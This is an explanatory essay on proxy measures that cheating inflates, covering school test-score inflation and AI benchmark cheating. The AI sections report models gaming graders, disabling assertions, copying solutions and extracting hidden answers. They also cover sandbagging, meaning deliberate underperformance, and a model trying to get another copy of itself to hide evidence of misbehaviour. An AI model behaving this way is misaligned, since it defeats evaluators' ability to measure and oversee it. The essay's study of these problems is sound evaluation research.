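# When cheating raises the score: proxy measures that cannot tell real gains from gaming

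## When a score goes up because of cheating

A proxy measure is a number that an evaluator uses in place of a quality that is hard to observe directly. Schools judge knowledge by exam marks, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) judge ability by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. Proxies are unavoidable, and they work well as long as the number and the quality rise and fall together. They fail when the people or systems under evaluation find a way to raise the number without improving the quality. In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza, a researcher who studies such failures, said that students or teachers may find ways to raise test scores without increasing knowledge. An evaluator who sees only the higher score cannot tell how much of the rise reflects real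 improvement.

### The quantities involved

Some learner drivers in Britain cheat on their theory test with a hidden earpiece linked to a concealed phone. According to The Independent's *The bizarre ways learners are cheating on driving tests as cases spike*, the authorities recorded 1,113 cases of technology-assisted cheating in theory tests in 2024/25. The examiners want to know whether a candidate understands the rules of the road, which is the true quality, Q. They see a mark, which is the proxy score, S. Taking answers through the earpiece is cheating, G, a behaviour that raises the score in a way the evaluator did not intend.

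A candidate knows 35 of the answers on a 50-question test, and a helper supplies ten of the others, so the mark is 45. The proxy gap, which is the score minus the true quality, is ten marks. The coupling, k, is the amount the score rises for each unit of cheating while true quality stays fixed. If each supplied answer counts as one unit, k is 1 here, because each adds a mark the candidate would have missed. If the helper instead reads out all 50 answers, 50 units of cheating add only 15 marks, and k falls to 0.3. If the helper is sending answers by phone and there is no signal, k is zero, however hard the candidate tries to cheat.

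A candidate who spends a month on practice papers may get a better mark partly from familiarity with the format and partly from knowing the rules better. Only the gain from familiarity belongs in the gap, because the gap is measured with true quality held fixed. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) treats the distinction between gaming and improvement as causal. In the paper's example, whether an employer who rewards punctuality gets more productive staff depends on whether punctuality causes productivity or is only correlated with it. The paper proves that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a causal problem of this sort.

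### Two ways to cheat an AI test

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, is meant to measure how well an AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) can repair real past bugs in open-source software. That ability is the true quality, and the proxy score is the share of tasks on which the repaired code passes a set of automatic tests. Hamin and Edelman, writing in November 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating and sorted what they found into two categories.

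Solution contamination occurs when an agent obtains information that reveals the solution. OpenAI's model o3 downloaded a newer version of the library it was meant to repair and read how someone else had fixed the bug. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag, GPT-5 looked up published walkthroughs and submitted the flag it found there. Leaks can also come from the test environment itself. CAISI discovered that one flag was in a configuration file that agents could open.

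Grader gaming means the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic grading. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that caused an assertion, a built-in check in the code, to fail. It disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed. On another benchmark, CVE-Bench, GPT-4o had to bring down a server through one particular security flaw. It sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding, and it got the point because the grader checked only whether the server was down.

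Copying a repair and disabling an assertion call for different remedies. Closer checking of the code can expose the bad work of an agent that disables an assertion, but it will find nothing wrong with a copied repair, which is good work even though it is not the agent's own. Cutting off internet access is a remedy for copying, but it would not have stopped an agent from disabling an assertion.

CAISI's logs also contain many cheating attempts that gained nothing. Agents often guessed at Cybench flags but never got one right. Some rewrote the SWE-bench test files, which the scoring system restores before grading. In these cases G is positive and k is zero, so counting attempts would badly overstate the effect on the score. The rate of successful cheating varies widely between tests. CAISI found it in under 5% of its logs on each benchmark, though these figures are lower bounds. *Every Model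 Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that models passed 41.5% of hacking tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

Evaluators disagree somewhat on where cheating begins. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or explicitly forbidden by the rules. CAISI goes by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the prompt contained a rule and whether or not the model understood it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, point out that an ordinary web search or file read can comply with every rule and still spoil a measurement if it lets the agent succeed without the ability under test. "Cheating" fits best where the behaviour breaks a rule or a clear expectation, while "gaming" also covers compliant behaviour that raises the score in the same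 way.

### A simple model

With every quantity in the same units, say tasks passed out of 100, the relation is:

S = Q + kG + error

The error is luck, good or bad, and averages zero. The proxy gap is everything on the right except Q. Where the gap grows with cheating, it is a correlated proxy gap. Between two dates, if k stays the same and luck is set aside:

rise in S = rise in Q + k × (rise in G)

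A steady amount of cheating inflates a score but does not change its trend. A system with 20 cheated passes in both years looks 20 tasks better than it is each year, but the change between the years is still correct. Similarly, if all systems gained equally from cheating, their ranking would stay the same. In practice, some gain more than others, and CAISI's *Background* notes that loopholes then penalise the models that follow the intent of the instructions most closely.

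A drop in cheating can also hide a real gain. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If a model has ten fewer cheated passes and ten more honest ones, its score stays the same even though it has improved by ten passes.

One simplification in the model is that it treats k as constant, when k usually varies. It falls when an evaluator closes a loophole, and the score then drops even though the system's ability and behaviour have not changed. It can also fall as cheating increases, as when the helper reads out answers the candidate already knows.

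### From 40 passes to 60

Suppose a system passes 40 of 100 tasks one year, all honestly, and 60 the next. A clean pass shows no sign of cheating, and a cheated pass shows some. Assume for now that the system cheats only on tasks it could not have done honestly, so k is 1. At least three different histories could produce these scores.

| What happened | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Reported score | Change in true quality |
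|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 60 | 0 | 60 | +20 |
| No improvement | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Decline | 30 | 30 | 60 | −10 |

The score rises by 20 tasks in all three rows. The evaluator can't tell from this rise which row is correct, because any changes in Q and kG that add up to 20 would produce the same total.

Dropping the assumption about k allows more possibilities. A system may look up an answer it could have worked out, because looking it up is quicker. If it did this for ten of the 30 cheated passes in the bottom row, it could really do 40 tasks, k is two thirds (20 extra passes from 30 acts of cheating), and the apparent decline was not real. The number of clean passes is therefore a lower bound on true quality, and a loose one if the system cheats for convenience.

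### Why more tasks do not help

Luck can noticeably shift scores in tests of this kind. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by up to six points depending on which run the evaluator picks. But if luck on one task doesn't affect the next, lucky and unlucky results increasingly cancel as the number of tasks grows. The typical error in a pass rate p over n tasks is then √(p(1 − p)/n). At a pass rate of 60%, this is 4.9 percentage points with 100 tasks and about half a point with 10,000.

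Each successful cheat pushes the score up, so the errors don't cancel out. A system that cheats its way through 20 tasks in 100 will cheat its way through about 2,000 in 10,000, and its pass rate will still be 20 points too high. Rerunning the test and averaging the results doesn't remove the error either. The evaluator gets a very precise estimate of Q + kG, and the narrow margin of error may make the figure look more trustworthy.

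### What can separate the cases

One remedy is to measure the same quality with a second test whose score the cheating raises less, or not at all. Call the second score S′ and its coupling k′. Luck aside, the two scores differ by (k − k′)G. If k′ is zero, the second score equals true quality, so the system that made no improvement gets 60 on the main test and 40 on the second. If half of the benefit of cheating carries over, the second score is 50, and an evaluator who treats it as true quality will report a false gain of ten tasks.

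For coding tasks, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding hidden tests that check different values. These can catch an agent that has written the expected answers into its code, but not one that has copied a repair, because the repair works on the new values too. Braganza recommends combining several proxies, especially ones that capture different aspects of the goal, but warns that each addition takes time and tends to create a need for another. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, see promise in pooling proxies because real-world evaluators observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy between it and the proxy. Pooling will not remove that discrepancy, though, if one trick raises all the proxies together.

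An evaluator can also inspect how the system got its score. CAISI had AI reviewers read the logs and had people confirm each reported case of successful cheating. Shao and colleagues require an audit to establish that the test exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result, so opening a hidden file and then ignoring it does not count.

Inspection misses some cases, so counts of cheating are lower bounds. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating, so asking them is a poor substitute. Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. Recorded cheating of all kinds in British driving tests rose from 1,940 cases to 2,844 in a year, and the agency in charge attributed the rise to both more cheating and better detection. Inspection also can't show what the system could have done without cheating. Even perfect inspection of a run with 30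 clean and 30 cheated passes would establish only that true quality lies between 30 and 60.

The remaining option is to test where cheating is impossible. Shao and colleagues define score inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it, which directly estimates kG. This difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in the paired comparisons they could make. The AI company Scale AI did something similar when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks and their answers. Performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI.

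If a block on cheating also removes honest help, comparing scores with and without the block overstates how much cheating raised the score, because losing that help lowers the score too. The agents in CAISI's evaluations used the internet mostly to install software packages and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI therefore decided to run its coding tests entirely offline but to let agents in its hacking tests install packages and visit a list of approved sites.

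### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the missing coupling

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe this problem. Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Campbell's law, which dates from the same period and is named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This distortion can affect true quality, because effort that goes into cheating may come out of honest work, as it could have in the history that ended with 30 clean passes.

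Both laws predict that gaming will appear once something depends on the score, but neither quantifies its effect. We cannot tell from them whether a rise of 20 tasks includes two cheated passes or 30, whether the benefit of cheating levels off, or whether it goes mostly to strong or weak candidates.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that when a measure is pushed very hard, the extra pushing can be useless for the goal or harmful to it, depending on how often extreme discrepancies between measure and goal occur. Their proof assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is seldom true of cheating. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption. In one of their cases, both quantities follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Choosing ever higher scores then keeps delivering higher quality,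 even though score and quality are barely correlated among the very top scorers. In another case, extreme discrepancies are common and the largest tend to accompany the lowest quality, so choosing the highest scores drives expected quality down to zero.

Data from real exams complicate the laws further. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about the skill at gaming and less about the rest. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students sat the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school check or as the entrance exam for the country's top universities. Under high stakes the gap between rich and poor students widened, which is consistent with wealthier families paying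 for test preparation. The score also became a better predictor of students' later performance at university, although Goodhart's law implies it should have become a worse measure. Test preparation breaks no rule, and its effects evidently carried some information about later success, so whether the measure deteriorated depends on whether Q is natural ability or performance at university.

### Scores that are too low on purpose

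Gaming can also push a score down. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) study sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities in an evaluation. The motive is that a low score on a test for dangerous abilities means fewer restrictions, because developers choose safeguards partly by the results. In the equation, k is then negative. A system that could pass 60 tasks but deliberately fails 20 of them scores 40. If it stops holding back the following year, its score rises by 20 with no change in ability.

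Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect this by setting two teams against each other. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The password let this team see the models' true ability, which evaluators normally can't do. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models without the password. After reading transcripts, varying the prompts and probing the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five models correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

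## School accountability tests in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

In the 1990s several American states and cities began to reward or punish schools for their students' test scores. Education Week (1994) reported that Kentucky schools would first become eligible for cash rewards or penalties in January 1995. The penalties could include a takeover of the school, according to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*. In Texas, students had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and scores counted in evaluations of teachers and principals. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its students reached national norms in reading. If the school didn't improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. In 2001 the federal No Child Left Behind law required every state to test elementary students each year, rate schools on the results and intervene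 in those that made too little progress.

Schools can respond to accountability tests by teaching better, and several studies from the period suggest that some did. Teachers can also concentrate on whatever the test usually covers. In Education Week (2008), Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing, compared a test to a political poll because both use a small sample to represent something much larger. If a maths course has ten topics and the test regularly draws on six, a teacher who spends all the lesson time on those six will raise the class's score while its knowledge of the other four declines. The teacher has broken no rule, and the students do know more about the six topics, but the score overstates their knowledge of maths. Koretz stressed that this happens even when the test is well designed and matches the curriculum.

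Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) cites research showing that some schools tried to feed students more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive students during testing. The paper itself studies outright cheating by teachers and administrators, such as changing students' answer sheets.

### A second test with nothing at stake

To find out how much of a gain was real, researchers needed a second test whose scores schools had little reason to inflate. The federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) came close. Only a sample of students in each state takes it, and the results have no consequences for them or their schools. Trained consultants run the sessions instead of classroom teachers. Each student answers part of a large pool of questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than a test that gives every student the same questions.

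In *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), written for the research organisation RAND, Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the large rise in Kentucky's state test scores was learning and how much was inflation. Between 1992 and 1994, leading up to the first rewards, fourth graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP, according to Education Week (2008). Koretz said the two should have moved roughly together and called the state gains "bogus". If NAEP measured the same reading ability, the whole state gain was inflation.

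Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for their schools' first gains than improved knowledge or skills.

In Texas, scores rose on both the state test and NAEP, but by very different amounts. The gains on the state test were so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared them with the NAEP gains in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* Because the tests use different scales, they divided each gain by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. For comparison, third graders in small classes in Tennessee read about 0.25 SD better than those in large ones.

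Fourth graders in 1998 scored higher in reading than fourth graders in 1994, but the gain was larger on the state test than on NAEP. White students' scores rose by 0.31 SD on the state test and 0.13 SD on NAEP, so the state gain was about 2.4 times as large. For students of colour, the gains were up to 0.49 SD on the state test and 0.15 SD on NAEP, a ratio of up to 3.3. If NAEP recorded only real improvement, nearly 60% of the white students' gain on the state test was inflation.

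The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black students. On NAEP, white fourth graders in 1998 scored a full standard deviation higher than black fourth graders in reading, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. One possible cause is heavier test preparation in low-scoring schools, where the pressure was greatest. Another is that the state test was too easy for the best students, whose scores could not rise further. That ceiling would also have held down the average gain, so it cannot explain why gains on the state test were so large.

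Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Across individual students, state maths scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on another maths test, somewhat less than the researchers expected. Averaging scores by school normally strengthens such correlations, but across these schools the correlation was only 0.02. A school's rank on the state maths test was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank on the other maths test. The three added tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88 across the same schools. This is the pattern to expect if some schools inflate their scores much more than others, though Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of Texas.

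Another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had recently reported that Texas did better on NAEP than other states once student background was taken into account. The two teams had asked different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described their reports as in direct conflict. Klein and colleagues did find one real success in fourth-grade maths, where NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the rest of the country. Even there, the gain on the state test was much larger.

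### What the second test can settle

A test like NAEP can show that a gain does not carry over to other questions on the same subject. It cannot show why. If Texas teachers spent more time on a skill that the state curriculum required and NAEP rarely tested, students really would have learned more, and only the state test would have registered it. With luck set aside and each coupling constant, the difference between the two gains is:

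difference in gains = (rise in Q − rise in Q′) + (k − k′) × (rise in G)

Here Q′ is the quality that the second test measures. The comparison isolates gaming only if Q and Q′ improved by the same amount. Klein and colleagues had not compared the content of the two tests in detail. They answered the objection by asking how different reading and maths could be in Texas from elsewhere. This is a fair reply for a gap of that size, but a weaker one for a small gap.

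Students have little reason to try hard on NAEP, which probably lowers their scores. Changes in those scores over time are still accurate if effort stays about the same.

Changes in who takes the test can distort scores more. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP, a low-stakes test, rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. In an analysis published by the National Center for Education Statistics, Lauress Wise noted that the share of students excluded from the test had also risen, from 3.9% to 8.9%. These were students with disabilities or limited English, and excluding more of them could have raised the average by itself. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a government-funded researcher checked the gain by comparing the excluded students with similar students who had taken the state's high-stakes reading test, and concluded that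 it was as large as first thought.

NAEP is also imprecise, because it relies on samples. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimated that about half of the variation in NAEP's two-year changes reflected real differences between states and the rest was sampling noise. The paper made 628 comparisons between state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024, each covering one state, grade, subject and two-year period. State test scores rose by about 0.05 SD more than NAEP scores, whereas studies of the 1990s and early 2000s had put the difference at about 0.08 SD. The researchers do not attribute the difference to gaming alone, since teaching that follows the state curriculum closely would have the same effect.

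State scores are far steadier than NAEP scores because they come from nearly every student. They run too high on average but still carry information. The correlation between state and NAEP trends was at least 0.47 after correction for noise, and at least 0.61 in the years since 2015. Reardon and colleagues used this to work out how much to discount a state's gain. On their recent figures, if a state's gain on its own test is 0.10 SD above average, its expected gain on NAEP is only about 0.02 SD above average. Under their model, the typical error of such a prediction is 0.025 SD, compared with 0.087 for taking the state gain at face value and 0.046 for relying on NAEP's noisy figure alone. Combining both tests gives the best estimate, with an error of 0.022.

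An evaluator can therefore use an inflated score after comparing such scores with a second measurement often enough to know how much to subtract. But that amount is an average, so it would be too small for a state that had inflated its scores more than most.

A test needs continuing comparison even if it was checked before anything depended on it. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argued that traditional validation methods are inadequate for gains made under pressure. Ho and Morgan Polikoff take the same view in their chapter on accountability in *Educational Measurement* (2026), and extend it to the many figures that officials now derive from test scores.

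### Chicago: a jump followed by a fall

NAEP gives no results for individual schools or students, so it cannot show who inflated a score. Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating in individual classrooms. They had every answer that Chicago students in grades 3 to 7 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, between 1993 and 2000. Staff had ample opportunity to cheat because schools received the exams a week or two early, and after the test teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

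An unusually large jump in a class's scores is a warning sign of cheating, but good teaching also produces one. The next year's scores help distinguish the two. Suppose students normally advance by one grade level a year, and two classes each gain 1.7, one because its teacher is excellent and the other because its teacher altered enough answers to add 0.7 to a normal year's gain. The well-taught students keep most of what they learned and gain roughly another grade level the next year. The others start from an inflated score, so a normal year's learning without cheating raises their score by only 0.3. One Chicago class that Jacob and Levitt suspected gained 1.7 grade levels and then lost ground the following year.

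To find such classes, they ranked each class's average gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. They then followed the same students into the next year and calculated:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores 1.81, while one that ranks 0.95 and then 0.50, as a well-taught class might, scores 1.15. Squaring gives extra weight to extreme jumps and falls.

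A fall in a class's scores the next year is better evidence of cheating than the initial jump, but it is not proof, because a class that was lucky on test day will also tend to score lower the next year. And if the next year's teachers cheat by the same amount, the scores won't fall.

### Suspicious answers

Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for separate evidence in the answers themselves. They used each student's background and other test scores to predict how likely that student was to choose each answer, then searched for the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions. It is suspicious if fifteen students in a weak class all get the last five questions right, because those are usually the hardest, but not if ten bright students all get the first five right.

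A careful cheater can avoid leaving a block of identical answers, so they added three measures: how similar the answers were across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether students missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. They combined all four measures into one ranking.

Across most of that ranking, classes with odder answers were only slightly more likely to show a jump and fall. Among the classes with the oddest answers, the likelihood rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the gentle slope from the middle of the ranking to the top and counted the excess above it as cheating. This assumes the slope would have stayed the same if every class had been honest. Depending on the cutoffs, they estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, and in 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests students took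 each year.

They also tested the method on simulated classes. When they assigned students to classes at random, it found no cheating. When they altered three answers for a quarter of the students in a class, it detected the cheating only 4% of the time, and with six answers altered for half the class, still less than 60% of the time. Scores vary so much from year to year that a moderate boost often does not stand out. The method wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher who produced the same gain as the six-answer cheating in only 2% of cases. The true rate of cheating was therefore probably well above the estimate.

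Stronger incentives increased suspected cheating in low-scoring classes, as Campbell's law would predict. Chicago put weak schools on probation and began to hold back students in certain grades who failed to reach a minimum score. In classes one SD below average, the probation policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Classes one SD above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. Cheating was also 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where it was harder because students sat two different exams.

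### The retests

*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports a direct test of the method. The Chicago school system invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for its annual retests. Its staff retested 117 classes three to four weeks after the spring 2002 exam, using a different version and guarding the answer sheets closely. The following year's scores did not yet exist, so Jacob and Levitt had to select classes by the jump in scores and the answer patterns alone. The retest scores then took the place of the following year's scores in showing whether a class's gain disappeared.

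The table gives the average gain since spring 2001, in points. A typical student gains about 15 a year.

| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| No large jump, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large jump, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
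| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

In maths, scores rose by 30.0 points in the classes of teachers suspected of cheating and by 28.8 points in the classes of teachers who appeared to be good, so nobody could have told the two groups apart by the size of the gain. On the retest, the suspected classes lost 10.7 points and the others lost 3.3.

A search for unusual gains would have missed the classes with suspicious answers but no large jump in scores. Cheating had hidden poor teaching in these classes. Their official results looked average, but the retest showed that the students had learned only about half as much as a typical class.

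The control groups' results largely answer a Chicago official's objection, raised in The Chicago Reporter, that students rarely do as well on a retest because the result doesn't count for them. Randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points, and classes with large jumps and ordinary answers gained slightly in reading. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade in which it had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating.

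The retests also support a common reply to critics of high-stakes testing, that an inflated gain may still contain real learning. In reading, the most suspicious classes ended up close to the city average once the cheating was removed. In maths they kept a gain of 19.3 points, above the average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt thought this was mainly because of how they had chosen the classes. Selecting for large jumps picked up some honest classes that had learned a lot, and the researchers could not screen these out without the following year's scores. Another possibility is that some good teachers cheat, though the earlier data pointed to cheating mostly in low-achieving classes. Either way, nearly two thirds of the maths gain in these classes was real.

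## METR's time-horizon measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. Chicago's officials could retest a class whose scores they doubted, but METR had no such check and had to decide how to count cheated attempts. Depending on that choice, its estimate of the model's time horizon, a measure of ability, ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

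### How the time horizon works

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The time horizon is often mistaken for how long a model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

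METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR thinks its times are probably too long because these people lack the background knowledge that a regular employee would have. When it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

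The model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = sigmoid(b(log h − log t))

Here, t is the length of the task and p is the model's chance of passing it. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. METR chooses the values of h and b that make the model's passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope, b, controls how quickly the chance of passing falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should pass 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the figures are 70% and 30%.

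The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

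METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a task set with few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR had warned since May that it considered results above 16 hours unreliable.

### What METR counts as cheating

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as behaviour that improves the model's performance in the evaluation by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, where the model was expected to solve the task within its constraints. Exploiting a bug can therefore count as cheating even if no rule forbids it. Read literally, the definition excludes the futile attempts to cheat that were so common in CAISI's logs, because they don't improve performance.

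On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and its staff also flag runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR usually marks a cheated run as a failure. It also tries to remove opportunities to cheat beforehand. When it put together the current set of tasks, it rewrote or dropped some old ones, partly because they were easy to "reward-hack", a common term for gaming an automatic grader.

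METR believes that the amount of cheating it finds depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks as well as on the model. A model may also conceal its cheating. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. It said that a future model that misbehaved much less could worry it more, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

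Better concealment would also distort the time horizon. Even under METR's strict scoring, a cheated run counts as a success if reviewers miss it. A model that cheated as much as its predecessor but hid it better would therefore get a longer time horizon without being more capable.

### Three estimates for one model

METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same set of runs.

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
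|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

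The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. It is this wide because discarding cheated runs left METR with no data on several long tasks. A task still counts if the model cheats on two of six attempts, but it drops out if the model cheats on all six. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it needed those to find the task length at which the model's success rate fell to half.

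None of these intervals accounts for the choice of scoring rule. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its families of similar tasks, the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, then refitting the curve. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks were included, but every attempt keeps its original label. The range of 5 to 40 hours therefore assumes that every cheated run was a failure.

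METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. To assess whether the model was dangerous, it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. From these, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

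The trend in time horizons makes the highest estimate, 270 hours, look implausible. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a horizon of about 12 hours. On METR's figures, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. Four months of growth at those rates gives about 23 to 32 hours by late June, which is within the intervals for both lower estimates and far below the highest. But METR built the trend from scores that normally count cheated runs as failures, so we can't use it to check whether that rule is right.

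The benchmark scores provide a second measurement, as NAEP did for state tests, but they are less useful if the model also cheated on those benchmarks. They also came from OpenAI, which developed the model. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

The problem had already appeared in a milder form with GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model that METR added to its public chart on 10 April 2026. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, Smith reported that METR's preliminary horizon for the model was 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with gamed runs included. The choice of rule therefore changed GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of 2.3, compared with more than 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith called the higher figure a failure of the benchmark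 and not a gain in capability. That goes too far, because GPT-5.4 may have been able to do some of the gamed tasks without cheating.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

More cheating is part of the reason for that difference. The rest lies in the way the curve converts passes into hours. Rearranging the formula gives:

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

Suppose that all the information about a model comes from 16-hour tasks and that the slope is fixed at 0.6, using natural logarithms. If the model passes 45% of its attempts, its horizon is about 11.5 hours. Raising the pass rate to 80%, which is less than double, makes the horizon 14 times as long, or about 161 hours.

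A slope of 0.6 is realistic because it implies that a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of about 1.2 hours at 80%, which is close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Each extra pass adds more hours to the horizon when the slope is shallower. With a slope of 1, the same change from 45% to 80% would raise the horizon from 13 hours to 64.

The same cheating also inflates a strong model's time horizon far more than a weaker model's. Raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 45% to 46% adds less than an hour to the horizon, but raising it from 79% to 80% adds nearly 16 hours. In a simple count of tasks passed, by contrast, replacing a failure with a cheated pass always adds one, whatever the model's level.

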